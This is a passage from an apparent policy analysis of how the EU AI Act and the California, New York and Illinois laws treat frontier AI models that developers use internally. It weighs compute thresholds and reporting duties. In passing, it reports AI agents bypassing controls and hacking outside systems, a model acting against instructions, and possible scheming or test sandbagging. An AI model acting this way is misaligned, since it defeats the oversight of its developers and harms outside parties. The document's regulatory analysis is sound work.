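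He also considers a broader argument, that using a model in one's own business counts as placing it on the market. An EU regulation on deforestation defines commercial activity to include use in a trader's own business. But Pistillo accepts that this reading would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service, which suggests that lawmakers did not intend it. One of his supporting examples, from the Commission's guidelines, is a model "used for internal processes". The Commission's FAQ limits that example to processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A developer that relies on an internal model to build its next commercial one arguably meets the first condition, though it could answer that its engineers would be able to build the new model without the internal one.

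The argument from systems is stronger, but it relies on a recital. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, and a recital cannot override an article. Pistillo uses this principle to set aside a sentence in recital 109 that would widen the exemption for research. A company could use the same principle against him by arguing that Article 2 deliberately leaves out general-purpose models in service and that recital 97 cannot add them. He answers that, on this narrow reading, the Act would oddly cover a company's internal tools that contain weaker, specialised models but exempt those that contain the most capable ones. This is a good reason to think lawmakers did not intend the narrow reading, although courts do not always correct odd gaps in a law.

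### The exemptions for research

Even if the Act generally covers internal models, Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo argues that the exemption covers making a model, but not later using it as a tool. If a developer uses model A to help train model B, the work on B may be exempt, but A is already in service.

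Article 2(6) is more difficult because it exempts AI models and systems that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. A general model that staff also use for legal work or customer support would not qualify. But a company might train a model only to do AI research and claim the exemption.

The scope of the exemption depends on what "scientific" means, which the Act does not define. Recital 25 mentions "product-oriented" research separately, so Pistillo draws the distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH defines scientific research as taking place under controlled conditions and in quantities below one tonne a year, while product research includes pilot plants and improvements to full-scale production. By analogy, training a small model to study why models deceive people would be scientific, and using an AI system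 to make the chips in a training cluster work more efficiently would be product-oriented. On this reading, most of the research that speeds up a developer's progress would fall outside the exemption.

Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has limits. Scale is a poor test of whether a project is scientific, because some plainly scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous. The EU's data protection law takes a broader view of scientific research, which includes technological development and privately funded work. Purpose is also hard to judge, because a general finding about how models learn may later become the basis of a product. Still, a company that trains a model to improve its next commercial model would struggle to show that science was the model's only purpose.

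### The problem of geography

The developers' strongest argument that the Act does not apply may be that they do their research in the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and a system that staff in California use on American machines is not obviously in service "in the Union". Pistillo notes that nobody yet knows how courts will interpret those words. The Act would be more likely to apply if staff in an EU office could use the system, but a company that wanted to avoid the Act could deny them access.

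The Act covers some AI systems outside the EU if people use their output inside it. For example, a company's engineers in Paris might use research produced by an internal system in the United States. But this rule, in Article 2, refers to AI systems and not to general-purpose models, so it probably would not by itself create a duty to notify the Commission about the underlying model.

This dispute matters little for models that a company intends to sell in the EU. The Commission expects notification of models with systemic risk "to be placed on the EU market", so it should learn of them during training and can ask questions while staff are using them internally. The same applies to a limited release. If any partner that received Mythos Preview used it in the EU, Anthropic would probably have placed it on the market there. The gap is widest for a model that a company uses only internally and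 only outside the EU, which may also be the model that speeds up its research most.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not fine providers for breaking these rules. It offered to work closely with companies that had signed the Code, and promised to treat incomplete compliance as good faith. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

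Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself if the information it has received is not enough. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for an incomplete or misleading answer to a request for information. In late August 2026, less than a month after gaining these powers, it issued binding requests for information.

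Requests under Article 91 could make up for much of what Measure 7.1 leaves vague, because the Commission chooses the questions. It could ask a provider what share of its research code a model had written, or which systems the model could change without human approval. The Code already lists the automation of AI research as a source of systemic risk, so the Commission could reasonably argue that it needs the answers. But a request to one company about one model covers only a single moment. Tracking research speedup would require regular reports from every developer, which Article 91 does not provide for.

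A company could refuse a request about a model that had never been on sale, on the grounds that the Act does not apply to the model. It could then challenge any fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final word on what the Act means. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but it alone enforces these rules and has said that it will follow its own interpretation. Until a company brings such a case, a developer that relies on the narrow reading risks a fine.

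## What a training-compute threshold leaves out

President Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act based a company's duty to report a model mainly on training compute, with thresholds of 10^26 and 10^25 FLOP respectively. Lawmakers in California and New York later used the higher figure too. Officials may therefore never hear of a model trained with less compute, however much the company uses it internally.

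### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Officials who want early warning need a measure that is available before a model is trained. A company can estimate training compute in advance, but it cannot test a model it has not trained or count the users of a product it has not launched.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) is an early and careful defence of the measure. Its main argument rests on scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction errors fall fairly predictably as its training compute rises. Models that make fewer such errors tend to be better at other tasks, and more capable models can do more damage. Compute is also hard to manipulate. A developer can make a model do badly on a test without making it less useful, but cutting training compute and changing nothing else usually produces a weaker model. Outsiders can check the figure too, since a cloud company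 knows how many chips a customer used, and for how long, without seeing the model's design or data.

Training cost also rises with compute. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in 2024, and ten times as much for 10^26, so a high threshold spares universities and most startups. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, which keeps the burden on the industry small.

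Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude guide to danger. Compute predicts a model's errors, errors predict capabilities, and capabilities predict risk, but each only loosely. They therefore want regulators to use the threshold only as an "initial filter". Crossing it should lead to notification and testing, and the test results should determine which safeguards a company needs. They compare this to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before it starts a full risk assessment.

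If the threshold is only a filter, catching a safe model does little harm. The company does some paperwork and testing, and in the EU it can argue that its model should be exempt. Missing a dangerous model is much worse, because nobody then takes a closer look. The most important objections are therefore those that show how a very capable model could stay below the threshold.

### More computing on each task

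Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, describes one way this could happen through inference scaling, which means spending more compute each time a model runs. He suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about a fivefold increase (0.7 orders of magnitude) in compute for pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, when a model learns to predict text.

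A model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP if it were given 10,000 times the usual inference. This assumes that each tenfold increase in inference improves performance as much as 0.7 tenfold increases in pre-training, so four of them are equivalent to 2.8. Ord rounds the result to 10^27. The studies he draws on give estimates from 0.5 to 1 for this rate, so the equivalent could be as low as 10^26 FLOP, which is still ten times the EU threshold, or as high as 10^28.

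Ord notes that many methods of using extra inference stop helping beyond some point, so a developer could not simply run an old model 100,000 times as long and expect it to perform better. But companies were quickly finding ways to push that point back. OpenAI showed its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. Since these are different models, the comparison doesn't show how much one model gains from extra inference alone.

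Extra inference helps most with tasks that take people a long time and have answers that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. Much of the engineering in AI research is like this. A developer could also spend far more on inference for a few important research problems than would make sense for ordinary customers. Inference scaling is therefore a bigger problem for a law about internal use than for one about public products.

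Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the EU threshold, Biden's order and the UK's emerging code of practice, and finds that none attaches any duty to inference. He would keep compute thresholds as a first screen but not rely on them alone. Hooker calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks the modest role thresholds are meant to play. That answers the complaint that compute measures risk badly, but inference scaling is a problem even if thresholds serve only as a first screen, because models that become more capable with more compute at inference can fall below them.

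### Cheaper ways to reach the same capability

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so over time stronger models fit under a fixed threshold. Cheaper chips let more companies afford a training run above the threshold, though they don't change how many FLOP a model needs. Heim and Koessler point out that these trends call for opposite changes to the threshold. Lowering it to keep up with better algorithms would bring in startups and academics, while raising it to spare those groups would miss more capable models.

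Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a faster route to the same result. *Beyond FLOPs*, a commentary by Cravath lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, notes that it can produce powerful capabilities with a fraction of the compute. New York's legislators tried to close this gap by also covering models distilled from a covered model. Under the EU's rule, the compute spent generating the training data counts, but it is less clear whether the compute used to train the stronger model should count too.

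The same technique could become part of a feedback loop. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. DeepMind had it play 25,000 games against itself, searching through many possible moves on each turn, and then trained it to predict the results of that search directly. The improved program could search better, and DeepMind repeated the process. A developer that did this with language models would spend much of its compute on running the current model to produce training data for the next.

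Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, raise a harder case, in which a developer uses a model above the threshold to discover a much more efficient design, then trains a new model with that design below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the new model should count because a covered model helped to invent it, and whether it matters if people did half the work. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such questions have answers, but that legislators would struggle to write them down clearly and keep them up to date. They also expect compute to become a worse guide if automated research takes off and makes training more efficient. In that case, a threshold would work least well in the situation that many of the reporting proposals are meant to detect.

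### Later training and smaller flagships

In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, because later training usually took about 1% as much. Within a year, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates that later training took 10 to 20% of the total, and many observers expected the share to grow. The EU's method includes later training, so it has remained more accurate.

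The change affected the size of flagship models. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch AI is a research organisation that estimates such figures from outside, since companies rarely publish them. It explains that new methods of training models to reason let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could spend $20 million and $2 million instead. Had OpenAI kept to its old pattern of growth, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

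GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. Epoch AI found that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a common outside estimate, most of these models would have been above the EU threshold but below the American one. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the smaller model o3-mini was unlikely to have reached the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, yet it matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out.

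Heim and Koessler had argued that improvements after pre-training were unlikely to let a model skip several generations of growth in compute. Epoch AI's estimate is consistent with that, because the reduction in compute was only about tenfold, while each new GPT generation had used roughly 100 times more compute than the last. But a tenfold reduction is as large as the gap between the European and American thresholds, and it would use up the safety margin that Heim and Koessler suggested regulators could add for future improvements.

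The shift to smaller flagships may not last. Epoch AI attributed it to a temporary opportunity, and in September 2025 it expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expected the most powerful models of the next few years to pass today's thresholds. If these forecasts are right, developers will still have to report most of their flagships.

The compute used in a final training run also reveals little about how much research a company does. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 probably took more total compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, which relies on press reports, found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training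 runs or serving customers. A government tracking only training compute could have seen the figure fall from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 while OpenAI's research grew.

Tools can make a model more capable without further training. A developer can connect a model to a code editor, give it a memory that lasts between sessions, or set several copies to work together. Ansari argues that an AI agent's capability can depend on this surrounding software as much as on the model. A company could make all these changes after filing its report without changing the model's training compute.

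### A year of use after one notification

A training-compute threshold also leaves out what a developer does with a model it has properly reported. Suppose the developer has 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip with a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, and averages 35% of that speed. Together, the chips perform about 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per second.

| What the chips do | Time | Compute used |
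|---|---|---|
| Train a model up to the EU threshold | About 3 days | 10^25 FLOP |
| Train a model up to the American threshold | About 33 days | 10^26 FLOP |
| Run a finished model | One year | About 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP |

A year of inference uses 11 times as much compute as the higher threshold and 110 times as much as the lower one, and none of it counts toward the training compute of the model being run.

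A model with 100 billion weights takes about 10^25 FLOP to train on 17 trillion tokens. Running it takes very roughly two operations per weight for each token, about a third as many as training. At that rate, the chips could process about 5.5 × 10^15 tokens in a year, more than 300 times the model's training data.

The calculation assumes, not quite realistically, that the chips run all year without a break, do only inference, and do it as efficiently as training. Developers divide their chips between training, experiments and customers, and chips are often less efficient at inference because they spend time waiting for data from memory. But if the chips ran at 10% of their top speed instead of 35%, a year of inference would still use about three times as much compute as the American threshold.

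The developer's report on its training compute would be the same whether it used those chips all year to serve customers or to do AI research. Biden's order had a separate reporting threshold for large clusters, and this one, with a combined peak speed of about 10^20 FLOP per second, would be almost exactly at it. The Commerce Department might therefore have learned where the chips were and how powerful they were, but not what the developer used them for.

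A law could keep training compute as the way to choose which models to cover, but improve the contents of the reports by requiring regular updates on how those models are used. One useful item would be the share of internal inference that goes to internally deployed models, which Charnock and colleagues want developers to report as a monthly average. But the updates would not cover models that never crossed the threshold, and a sudden rise in internal use would not trigger a report between the scheduled dates.

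### Other ways to decide who must report

An extreme case shows how the alternatives differ. Suppose the developer with 100,000 chips trains a model using 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which takes less than two days, then spends the rest of the year running it for its own AI research and sells nothing. At $1.80 per chip per hour, the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed, the training costs about $7 million and the whole year's computing costs about $1.6 billion.

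| Trigger | Would the developer have to report? |
|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | No, because it used half that amount |
| More than $100 million a year spent on training compute | No, because it spent about $7 million |
| AI revenue above $500 million a year | No, because it has no customers |
| More than, say, $1 billion a year spent on all AI research and development | Yes |
| Dangerous capabilities in tests | Only if somebody tests the model and finds them |
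| More than, say, 10^26 FLOP of inference a year | Yes, because it used about ten times as much |

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating AI developers instead of individual models. They suggest basing coverage on a company's total yearly spending on AI research and development, or on compute. Some of a company's risks come from activities not tied to any single model, such as how it guards its research secrets or watches for employees who might sabotage safety systems. American law already regulates financial and insurance firms as whole companies, because their risky products change quickly. The approach would cover only about five to ten frontier companies in the United States. It suits internal use especially well, since a company would stay covered all year whichever models it ran and whether or not it sold them.

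A threshold based on AI research spending would be a poor measure of danger. A company could spend a billion dollars on harmless specialised systems, while a small laboratory that distilled someone else's model could stay under the limit. Lawmakers would also need to define which spending counts as AI research, and companies could divide it among subsidiaries. In a May 2026 letter to President Trump, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, proposed adding affiliated companies' figures together to prevent this. But its test covers only developers that spend $100 million a year on training compute or earn $500 million from AI, so the small laboratory would escape it.

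The venture capital firm a16z prefers thresholds based on revenue to ones based on compute or training cost (*To help AI startups compete, use revenue based thresholds*). It invests in startups, so it has an interest in exempting them, but revenue is a clear figure that companies already calculate. Revenue is the least suitable trigger for reporting internal use, however, because internal use brings in no revenue of its own.

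Capability tests measure what governments want to know more directly than training compute does. The Center for Data Innovation proposes that Congress direct CAISI to develop a definition based on capabilities and update it as models improve. Heim and Koessler explain why such tests are hard to use as a first filter. A company can run them only after it has at least partly trained the model, it may choose the tests that suit it, and a failed test doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. Some models might also do badly on purpose. And a company would have to test a secret model to find out whether it had to report the model.

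A trigger based on inference would capture use directly. Ord objects that such a rule would be more complicated, because it would depend on how a company used a model as well as on the model itself. That matters for a law meant to separate dangerous models from harmless ones, but much less for a law meant to inform officials about internal use. Verifying inference is a harder problem. Ansari reviewed twenty ways to monitor, verify or control inference and found that fifteen already had a commercial technical basis, but that these were reliable only when the company running the model cooperated. With internal use, that company is the developer, which also controls the records.

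A trigger based on all research compute would also include experiments. But a developer can switch chips between serving customers and research from one hour to the next, so a regulator would need common rules for which hours count as research.

Scientists have not settled on any of these measures. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) found that researchers disagree over whether to use compute thresholds alone, combine them with other measures or avoid them. It suggests studying tests that combine compute and evaluation results. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and advise lawmakers to allow both the measure and the number to be changed.

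A law's coverage also depends on how it combines its tests. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. The cost condition would have protected smaller companies as chips became cheaper, but a model below the compute threshold would have been exempt however much its developer spent. Requiring a company to report if it exceeds either a training threshold or a limit on total research spending would close that gap, but it would also cover more companies that pose little risk. By Heim and Koessler's reasoning, that is acceptable if the first duty is light, such as a short notice to the government, and officials demand more only after reviewing the answers.

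## State laws on internal use in California, New York and Illinois

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed a lighter bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and, according to the National Law Review, made California the first state with broad safety and transparency requirements for developers of advanced AI. SB 53 explicitly covers internal use, and New York and Illinois have since passed laws that repeat most of its wording. A Reuters explainer carried by CNA in September 2026 reported that no single federal law deals specifically with companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Unless Congress overrides the state laws, they are therefore the main source of US requirements to report on internal models.

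### Who has to report in California

SB 53 added sections 22757.10 to 22757.16 to California's Business and Professions Code. The text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a public database of AI laws. Under the law, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue, so Google DeepMind's total would include Google's. Only large frontier developers have to plan for internal use and report on it.

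A company that trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, uses it only for its own research and has no customers yet would have to report serious incidents to the state, but nothing about ordinary internal use. If it had trained the model with less than 10^26 FLOP, it would have no duties at all.

"Only a handful" of models meet the compute condition today, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, which cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The definitions may change before then. The California Department of Technology must review them every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and send the Legislature any recommended changes, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. It has to consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law covers it, and whether outsiders can check this.

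### What California requires for internal use

Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use. Internal use is not deployment, and neither is giving a model to an outside evaluator for testing. A developer must publish a transparency report with each new release, but it therefore does not have to publish one for a model it uses only internally.

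Internal use comes under a different document, the frontier AI framework, in which a large developer describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The company must publish the framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. Section 22757.12(a) lists ten topics for it, and three of them concern internal models directly:

- how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally";
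- how it protects the weights of unreleased models from theft and tampering;
- how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The law leaves the substance of the framework to the company, but a company that breaks its own framework breaks the law.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. An internal model that writes code for its successor could well pose a risk of evading control. But faster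 research, however large the speedup, is not a catastrophic risk under this definition.

Section 22757.12(d) requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" it makes of the catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates to the office in writing. The law does not specify what the assessment must examine or how much of it the summary must include. Because the duty covers "any assessment", it applies only if the company has made one. A company that made no assessments would struggle to show that it was following its framework, but one whose framework provides for one assessment a year could have little to put in three of its four quarterly summaries.

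Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. If Anthropic filed its summaries at the end of each calendar quarter, it could have told California about the model on 31 March, five weeks later and a week before the public announcement. If staff had instead begun using the model on 1 April, they could have used it for three months before the next summary was due.

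California's bill originally required public disclosure of risk assessments of internal models, but late amendments replaced this with confidential summaries, according to a State Assembly bill analysis. The Legislature explained in the Act that the assessments might contain information that could threaten public safety. This concern is reasonable, since an honest assessment would describe weaknesses in a company's safeguards. However, secrecy also prevents outside researchers from noticing that an assessment is thin, or that two companies have reached opposite conclusions from similar evidence.

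### Incidents and penalties

Any frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office must ask on its reporting form whether the incident involved internal use.

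Section 22757.11(d) defines an incident much more narrowly than the word suggests. Theft of or tampering with a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, counts only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. The only category that does not require harm is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This behaviour counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

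Recent cases suggest that this definition leaves out a lot. According to CNA, OpenAI said its agents had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic has reported that Claude models hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. CNA mentions no deaths, injuries or billion-dollar damage in either case, so only the deception category could apply. A model that gets past a control has not necessarily deceived anyone, and the developer makes the initial judgment about whether it did. The model that published its NanoGPT result against OpenAI's instructions would be even harder to fit into the definition.

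A large developer that breaks the law faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. The penalty covers missing summaries, unreported incidents, breaches of the company's own framework, and materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements made reasonably and in good faith. Assembly amendments cut the maximum from $10 million. For a company that only just meets the revenue condition, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, far below the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover. The penalty section does not mention smaller frontier developers, so it provides no fine for one that hides an incident.

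### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaced the original text with one close to California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

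New York's framework must cover the same topics as California's, including all three on internal models, but New York requires a company to describe its approach "in detail". Companies send summaries of internal-use assessments to a new office in the Department of Financial Services every three months, unless the office agrees to a company's request for a different schedule. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has.

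California has no equivalent of New York's registration requirement. Under section 1428, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew every two years. The statement identifies the company, its New York offices, its main owners and three contacts, but does not list its models. Registered developers also share the cost of running the office, which should help the office hire people who can understand the summaries.

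Section 1429 of New York's law is the most promising provision for internal use. It lets the office make rules and consider further reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency, so New York could use it to specify what the summaries must contain. In California, the only regulations SB 53 expressly allows the emergency office to make are those recognising equivalent federal rules on incidents.

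New York's law is geographically narrower, applying only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. Crowell & Moring argue that the state laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users there, but that test does not settle whether the laws cover a model with no outside users. A company whose staff used an internal model only in California could argue that the model did not belong in its New York summaries, though the model would be operating partly in New York if engineers in a Manhattan office also used it.

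### Illinois's SB 315

Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law, published by the Illinois General Assembly as the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also repeats California's provisions on internal use. Summaries go to the state's emergency management agency every three months, or on another schedule that the agency accepts.

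Illinois requires large developers to have a framework only from 1 January 2028, but its duty to send summaries has no separate start date, so that duty seems to begin a year earlier. During 2027, companies may therefore be summarising assessments before any Illinois framework governs them. They will probably send Illinois what they send California.

Illinois's main addition is a yearly independent audit, also from 2028. Section 10(d) requires the auditor to examine compliance with all of section 10, so the auditor would have to check whether the company carried out the internal-use assessments promised in its framework and whether it sent the summaries. The company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy.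 Because the audit concerns compliance, a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

A separate provision requires Illinois to designate federal rules that developers can follow instead of the Act. Those rules must include incident reporting and independent audits at least roughly equivalent to Illinois's own, but they do not have to include summaries of internal use. A developer that followed them could arguably stop sending the summaries.

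| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on a schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency accepts |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
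| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Compulsory outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Share of research done by AI, or research speedup | Not required | Not required | Not required |

If each missing summary counted as a separate violation, a company that sent none for a year would risk penalties of up to $4 million in California and up to $10 million each in New York and Illinois.

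### What a summary should contain

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's guide to risk reports on internal use is meant to supply the detail that the laws leave out. It sets out a single standard for reports that would satisfy SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice. It does not cover Illinois, but the Illinois wording is close enough to California's that the same report should work there.

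The paper recommends a report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The developer should argue that the model is safe to use, describe its safeguards and state what risk remains. To keep the work manageable, the developer can usually focus on its most capable or highest-risk internal model, which may not be its newest.

The guide groups the evidence under two dangers, a harmful model and a malicious insider, and lists indicators for each under three risk factors. According to the guide, harm requires all three factors and at least one of the dangers. A developer can therefore make its case with convincing evidence that any one factor is absent, and a regulator can see which claim to question. The guide intends the insider indicators mainly for confidential reports, presumably because details of how a company watches its staff would help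 a thief.

The guide reads the laws somewhat generously when it says that all three frameworks require internal-use reports to describe safeguards and remaining risks. The two state laws require a summary of any assessment but don't say that it must cover either subject, so a short letter saying that the company had assessed its internal models and found the risk low might satisfy the wording. The guide also ties a report to the arrival of a new model, while the state laws require reports on a calendar schedule. A company that followed the guide would have reported on Mythos Preview around 24 February.

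The guide is voluntary, but New York could use its rulemaking power to require something similar. Companies that file the same document everywhere would then probably send the fuller version to California and Illinois too.

### Three gaps, checked against the wording

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared SB 53 and the RAISE Act with the EU's rules and a federal bill. They found that unclear scope, assessments made at a single point in time and a lack of independent information could let internal systems escape oversight. The text of the state laws largely supports these findings, although some of the problems arise in slightly different places than the ones they identify.

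Neither state defines "extensive" internal use, and they object that nobody can therefore say when development turns into regulated use. But the word appears only in the requirement to describe how a company reviews its safeguards before a major decision. The requirements to manage catastrophic risk from internal use and to send summaries apply whether or not that use is extensive, so a company could not avoid them by claiming that its internal use was modest. Two bigger loopholes are the phrase "any assessment", which lets the company decide what it assesses and when, and the revenue condition, which exempts a well-funded developer with nothing to sell.

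A fixed assessment can become outdated because an internal model can keep changing. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that a company assesses in January, then adjusts every day in February while connecting it to new tools. By March it may be much more capable, but if the company considers each change minor, nothing triggers a new disclosure. They blame this partly on the provision that lets a company define when it has "substantially modified" a model. In California's text, that definition applies only to the public reports on released models, so the problem is worse than they suggest: no change to an internal model, however large, triggers a report by itself. The three-month schedule is still the most frequent in any of the rules they examined, and it would be adequate for tracking change over years if the summaries contained comparable figures.

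Their third objection is that officials know only what companies tell them. A regulator often cannot demand information from a company until it knows that a law covers that company, and the company holds the facts that determine this, such as training compute. California has no register of developers. This may matter little at present, since companies with $500 million in revenue and models of this size are few and well known. It is harder to find out which models they run internally, and the registers in New York and Illinois do not show this.

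Officials also cannot easily check what they receive. The states require summaries, not the underlying test results, and give the receiving offices no express power to demand the full assessment. All three laws require officials to review incident reports, but none requires them to review the summaries. Illinois's audit requirement, which came after Kwon and Casper's paper, partly meets the objection because someone outside the company will see the underlying documents. But the auditor reports on compliance, and the state may receive redacted copies.

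Sharing the summaries is another difficulty. New York's office may share them with other government bodies, which could include CAISI. The California and Illinois laws expressly allow officials to share incident reports but do not mention sharing the summaries. A federal agency that wanted to compare several developers would find New York the easiest of the three states to work with.

### AI research and the first summaries

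None of the three states requires a developer to list its internal systems or to report what share of its research AI carries out or how much AI speeds that research up. A summary might describe a model's capabilities if the company tested whether the model could help make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It might also mention automated research if the company's own framework treats it as a warning sign, since SB 53 lets developers set their own thresholds, but companies would not have to measure it the same way. New York's rulemaking power is the most likely route to figures on AI's share of research or research speedup. The office would have to justify requiring them on safety and transparency grounds, because the Act's definition of catastrophic risk does not include research speedup.

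Almost nothing is publicly known about the summaries that companies have filed so far. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, run by the emergency office's cybersecurity centre, links to a secure portal for incident reports and summaries but gives no figures on either. On the standard schedule, each large developer should have sent about three summaries by early October 2026, but neither the state nor any developer appears to have published one or said how many have been filed. The office must limit access to staff who need the information, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law, though a company would be free to publish its own.

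The states' yearly reports will add little at first. California's, due from 1 January 2027, must contain anonymised information about incidents but need not mention the summaries. New York's reports, from 2028, and Illinois's, from 2029, can include anything officials consider relevant to the safety of frontier models, so they could describe in general terms what developers have said about internal use.

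## Researchers' lists of what developers should report

The state laws let companies decide almost everything that goes into an internal-use summary. Researchers have proposed two detailed lists of what such a report could contain. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues described 14 ways to measure how far a company has automated its AI research and what effects this has had. Later that year, Charnock and colleagues published 15 questions for developers to answer about the models they use internally. Both papers build on an earlier proposal that focused more on documents than on measurements.

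### An early proposal: documents before first use

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. No US state had a law on internal use at the time. The researchers worried that a company might unknowingly give AI research to a "scheming" model, one that hides its real goals from its developers, and that the model could then plant flaws in its successors. They also worried that automated research might put one company so far ahead, without anyone outside noticing, that it gained enough power to threaten democratic institutions.

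Researchers have recommended that each company have a technical team test a model before staff start using it, and that an oversight board, preferably made up of outsiders, decide whether to allow the use. The board would give selected government agencies a system card for the model, the company's policy on who may use it and for what, and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. In the most serious situations, it would add a safety case, a structured argument that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in the setting where the company uses it. Agencies might be able to veto some decisions.

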